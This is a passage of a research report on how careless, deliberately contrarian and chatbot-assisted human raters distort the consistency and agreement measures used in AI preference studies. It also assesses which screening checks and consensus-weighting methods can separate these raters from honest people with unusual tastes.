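Most of these estimates concern written answers, and the rate for pairwise comparisons may be quite different. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so a rater has less reason to ask a chatbot. But reading two long answers carefully also takes effort, and a rater who lets a chatbot choose leaves no suspicious text to detect.

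Sehgal and colleagues' data show that some people do delegate choices. Choices, ratings or other short fixed answers appeared in 53% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.5% of all submissions. The paper doesn't report how many tasks of this kind the workers did without help, so we cannot calculate what share of them they delegate.

Xu and Malkin think that some suspected chatbot users in their survey pasted AI answers into the open questions and clicked through the rest at random. One multiple-choice question checked whether participants had understood a paragraph. Leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of everyone else.

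A contractor who had trained models for several firms similarly told Cox that they either chose between outputs at random or would "purposely choose the [worst] output". A developer who worries only about AI use would miss both habits, which affect the test differently from an automated rater.

### What each kind of bad rater does to the measures

Suppose honest raters repeat 80% of their answers (A) and agree with each other 65% of the time (B). Now replace a fifth of the panel with random clickers, who repeat only half of their answers. The panel's A becomes

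0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

If the replacements are automated raters that repeat 95% of their answers, A rises to 83% instead. So the same amount of cheating can make people look either less or more consistent.

We find B by looking at pairs of raters. In a large panel, 64% of pairs have two honest raters, 32% have one honest rater and one replacement, and 4% have two replacements. The table assumes that the order of the responses doesn't affect honest raters, and that someone who deliberately picks the worse response is as consistent as an honest rater but agrees with honest raters only 35% of the time. The automated raters all run the same language model, so they agree with each other 95% of the time, and they agree with people as often as people agree with each other.

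| The other fifth of the panel | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, like the rest | 80% | 65.0% | 15.0 points |
| Clicks at random | 74% | 59.6% | 14.4 points |
| Always picks the left, with the order fixed | 84% | 61.6% | 22.4 points |
| Always picks the left, with every repeat swapped | 64% | 59.6% | 4.4 points |
| Deliberately picks the worse response | 80% | 55.4% | 24.6 points |
| Automated, all running one language model | 83% | 66.2% | 16.8 points |

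(In the row with swapped repeats, each rater first sees the responses in a random order.)

If a rater always picks the left response, their consistency depends entirely on whether the researcher switches the two responses' sides when repeating a comparison. The protocol switches them in a random half of the repeats, which gives this rater an A of 50%, the same as someone who clicks at random. This is fair because neither is responding to the text.

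Random clickers do less harm when the researcher uses the same panel to measure A and test the model. In the earlier example, a model predicts 72% of honest raters' choices, for a normalised accuracy of 90%. Adding random clickers to the panel lowers the model's accuracy to 67.6%, but it also lowers A to 74%, so the normalised accuracy is 91%. If the researcher then removes the clickers before testing the model but keeps the old A, the normalised accuracy is 72/74, or 97%, and the model appears to have almost nothing left to learn.

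Deliberately bad raters are more misleading. A does not change, while B falls by nearly ten points, so the panel appears to have strong and very personal tastes. The ceiling formulas put the best individual model's minimum advantage over the best population model at 13.6 points, up from 2.6. That advantage is real for this panel, since an individual model could learn to predict the bad raters by reversing its usual answer, but it comes from their sabotage rather than their tastes.

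Automated raters that share a language model raise B, which makes a common taste look stronger. The effect is small at first because it depends on how often two of them are paired. B is 66.2% when they make up a fifth of the panel, 72.5% at half, and 84.2% at four fifths. Four fifths is roughly the share of suspected AI users Xu and Malkin found on MTurk, and a researcher could easily mistake a B of 84.2% for broad human consensus. With only a few automated raters, though, A rises faster than B, so the gap widens slightly and individual taste also looks stronger.

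These calculations treat each account as entirely honest or entirely automated. But Sehgal and colleagues found that people usually consult ChatGPT for part of a task. Suppose everyone on the panel delegates a random fifth of their comparisons to ChatGPT in each session. They will sometimes answer a question themselves the first time and use ChatGPT the second time, and those two answers match only 65% of the time. A then falls to about 76%. If they delegate the same fifth both times, perhaps because those comparisons are the hardest, A rises to 83%.

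A third possibility is that the person behind an account changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. If someone sells their account between the two sessions, the researcher compares two people's answers and records their agreement, about 65%, as one person's test-retest agreement.

Assuming that a fifth of raters are automated is pessimistic for a well-run platform. If 1% were automated, A would rise by only 0.15 points, far less than its margin of error in a study of the size budgeted earlier. Random clicking could matter more, since Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers had several times the effect of automation and AI assistance.

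### Can a model succeed by spotting the automated accounts?

An individual model can also learn what kind of account gave the ratings. Suppose one response in each pair is longer, and every person has the same 70% chance of choosing the shorter one. A fifth of the accounts are automated and choose the longer one 95% of the time.

The best population model predicts that everybody will choose the shorter response, and it is right 57% of the time. An individual model can learn from past choices which accounts favour length, and it is right 75% of the time. The individual model gains 18 percentage points even though no person on the panel has any individual taste.

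The protocol's control, a comparison with another rater's model, does not detect this. A randomly chosen other account is often of the wrong kind, so its model is right only about 54% of the time. The rater's own model therefore beats both of the others, which would normally indicate individual taste.

The gain for each rater would reveal the problem here, because it is zero for every person and 90 points for every automated account. But this check can fail. If people chose the shorter response only 60% of the time, the automated accounts would make the longer one the majority choice overall. The population model would then predict only about 40% of people's choices correctly, and an individual model would improve predictions for every person by 20 points, although they all share the same preference. Researchers should therefore remove the suspected accounts and refit both models, rather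 than just exclude those accounts from the final score.

### Which checks work?

The repeats that the test already needs are also a good way to catch careless raters. Suppose each rater has 20 repeats, half of them swapped, and the researcher excludes anyone who gives the same answer on 12 or fewer. This removes 87% of random clickers and only 3% of honest raters whose true repeat rate is 80%, but it also removes about 40% of honest raters whose true rate is 65%, perhaps because they got many close calls. A filter like this can change the result by removing careful people, as with the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

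Even if everyone is honest, excluding low scorers also raises A, because some of them were just unlucky. The researcher can avoid this by using some of the repeats to filter raters and the rest to calculate A.

Known-answer items are pairs in which one response is plainly broken, for example because it answers a different question. A random clicker has about a 3% chance of getting all five right in a set of five, and someone who picks the worse response on purpose will fail them all. The items have to test for errors, not style, or they will exclude people for their taste.

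Neither check works well against automated raters, which repeat their answers reliably and can recognise a broken response. Lin (2026) says in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Gordon and colleagues had chatbots take their survey, and the chatbots did better than people on almost every measure. The accounts the researchers had detected on MTurk did badly, so they were probably old-fashioned scripts.

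Timing is a weaker sign of AI use than many researchers assume. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use mentioned unusually fast answers as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Speed limits may still catch people who click without reading. Software that detects AI-written text cannot check a choice between two buttons, and Sehgal and colleagues note that Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers screens only open-ended questions.

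Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but they don't show who is answering in a given session. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says it combines "bank-grade ID verification" with checks for non-human behaviour that were 100% accurate in the company's own tests. A person who passes the identity check can still ask a chatbot which response to choose.

Making AI harder to use may replace one kind of bad rater with another. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27%, and 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In a preference study, the equivalent change would replace automated raters, which raise A, with random clickers, who lower it. Asking people not to use AI may do less damage. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, none seemed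 to, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask. That difference is small enough to be chance.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies. Removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if anyone could have identified them beforehand. At present, a worker's approval record would not help, because researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest running a first study to find reliable participants and inviting only them to the main one. For a study of taste, the result depends heavily on how the first study defines "reliable".

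### When an unusual taste looks like unreliability

A common way to judge raters is by how well they agree with everyone else. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this idea to clean preference data before training. They assume each comparison has a hidden "true preference", which is either one of the two responses or a tie. Their algorithm starts with a rough estimate of these true preferences, calculates how often each rater reports them correctly, and updates the estimate by giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate. It repeats this until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three kinds of true preference.

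The method scores each rater against a "true preference", which the researchers say is only a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. Suppose ten people judge the same pairs of responses, which differ only in length. Eight always prefer the shorter response, two always prefer the longer one, and nobody makes a mistake. Leaving ties aside, the algorithm will treat the shorter response as the true preference, giving the eight a reliability of 100% and the two a reliability of 0%. Someone who clicked at random without reading would score about 50%, and so would be rated more reliable than the two honest raters in the minority.

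The method then gives each comparison a training weight, which is higher when reliable raters agree. If all ten people counted equally, the 8–2 split would have a weight of about 0.64 (with the method's scaling coefficient set to 1). But the method now ignores the two dissenters, so it treats the split as unanimous and gives it the maximum weight of 0.88. The language model then learns the majority's taste more strongly than it would have if the researchers had noticed the disagreement.

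Real minorities are rarely this extreme, but the same confusion arises with moderate scores. A perfectly consistent person who shares the majority's view on 65% of pairs will match the consensus 65% of the time. So will someone who shares the majority's view on every pair but answers 70% of them at random. A retest would tell them apart, because the first person would repeat all of their answers and the second only about 55%.

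Huang and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues had found so much disagreement. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. The researchers drop ties before training, which removes many disputed pairs. They attribute the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref to too little data, since those raters had judged very few pairs. A filter based on these scores could therefore exclude raters just because they are new.

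HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label in every list as the work of one rater, the second as the work of another, and so on. They found consistent differences between these positions, but a position's score is not reliable evidence about any one person.

The method improved most of the benchmark results. For example, with direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. These benchmarks use automated judges to compare a model's answers with those of an older model. A higher win rate can show that the judges preferred the answers of a model trained on the cleaned data more often, but not whether the raters who lost influence were careless or just had different preferences.

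Consensus weighting is also vulnerable to automated raters. If three of the five accounts judging a pair run the same language model, they usually form the majority, and consensus weighting will rate the two people as unreliable. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a solution for multiple-choice labelling. They measure how strongly workers' answers correlate after accounting for a language model's own labels for the same items. Two workers who agree only because both copied a chatbot get no credit for agreeing. But a person whose taste nobody else shares would also get little credit, so their method is safer for factual labels than for preferences.

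The following table shows how each kind of rater would usually do on the three main checks:

| Rater | Swapped repeats | Known-answer items | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with an unusual taste | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Clicks at random | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Always picks the left | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Deliberately picks the worse response | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Automated | Pass | Pass | Usually pass |

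For a study of individual taste, the consensus check adds little. Repeats and known-answer items already catch every bad rater it catches, and only the consensus check excludes the raters who matter most to such a study, those with unusual tastes.

None of the three checks reliably catches an automated rater. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend supervised sessions when a study depends on answers from humans, and advise researchers who filter online data to report results from before and after filtering. A preference study could combine these recommendations by having a few dozen people judge some of the test pairs in a supervised room, with the same delay before the retest. If the online panel had a much higher A or B on those pairs, automated raters could be the reason, but so could other differences between the two groups.
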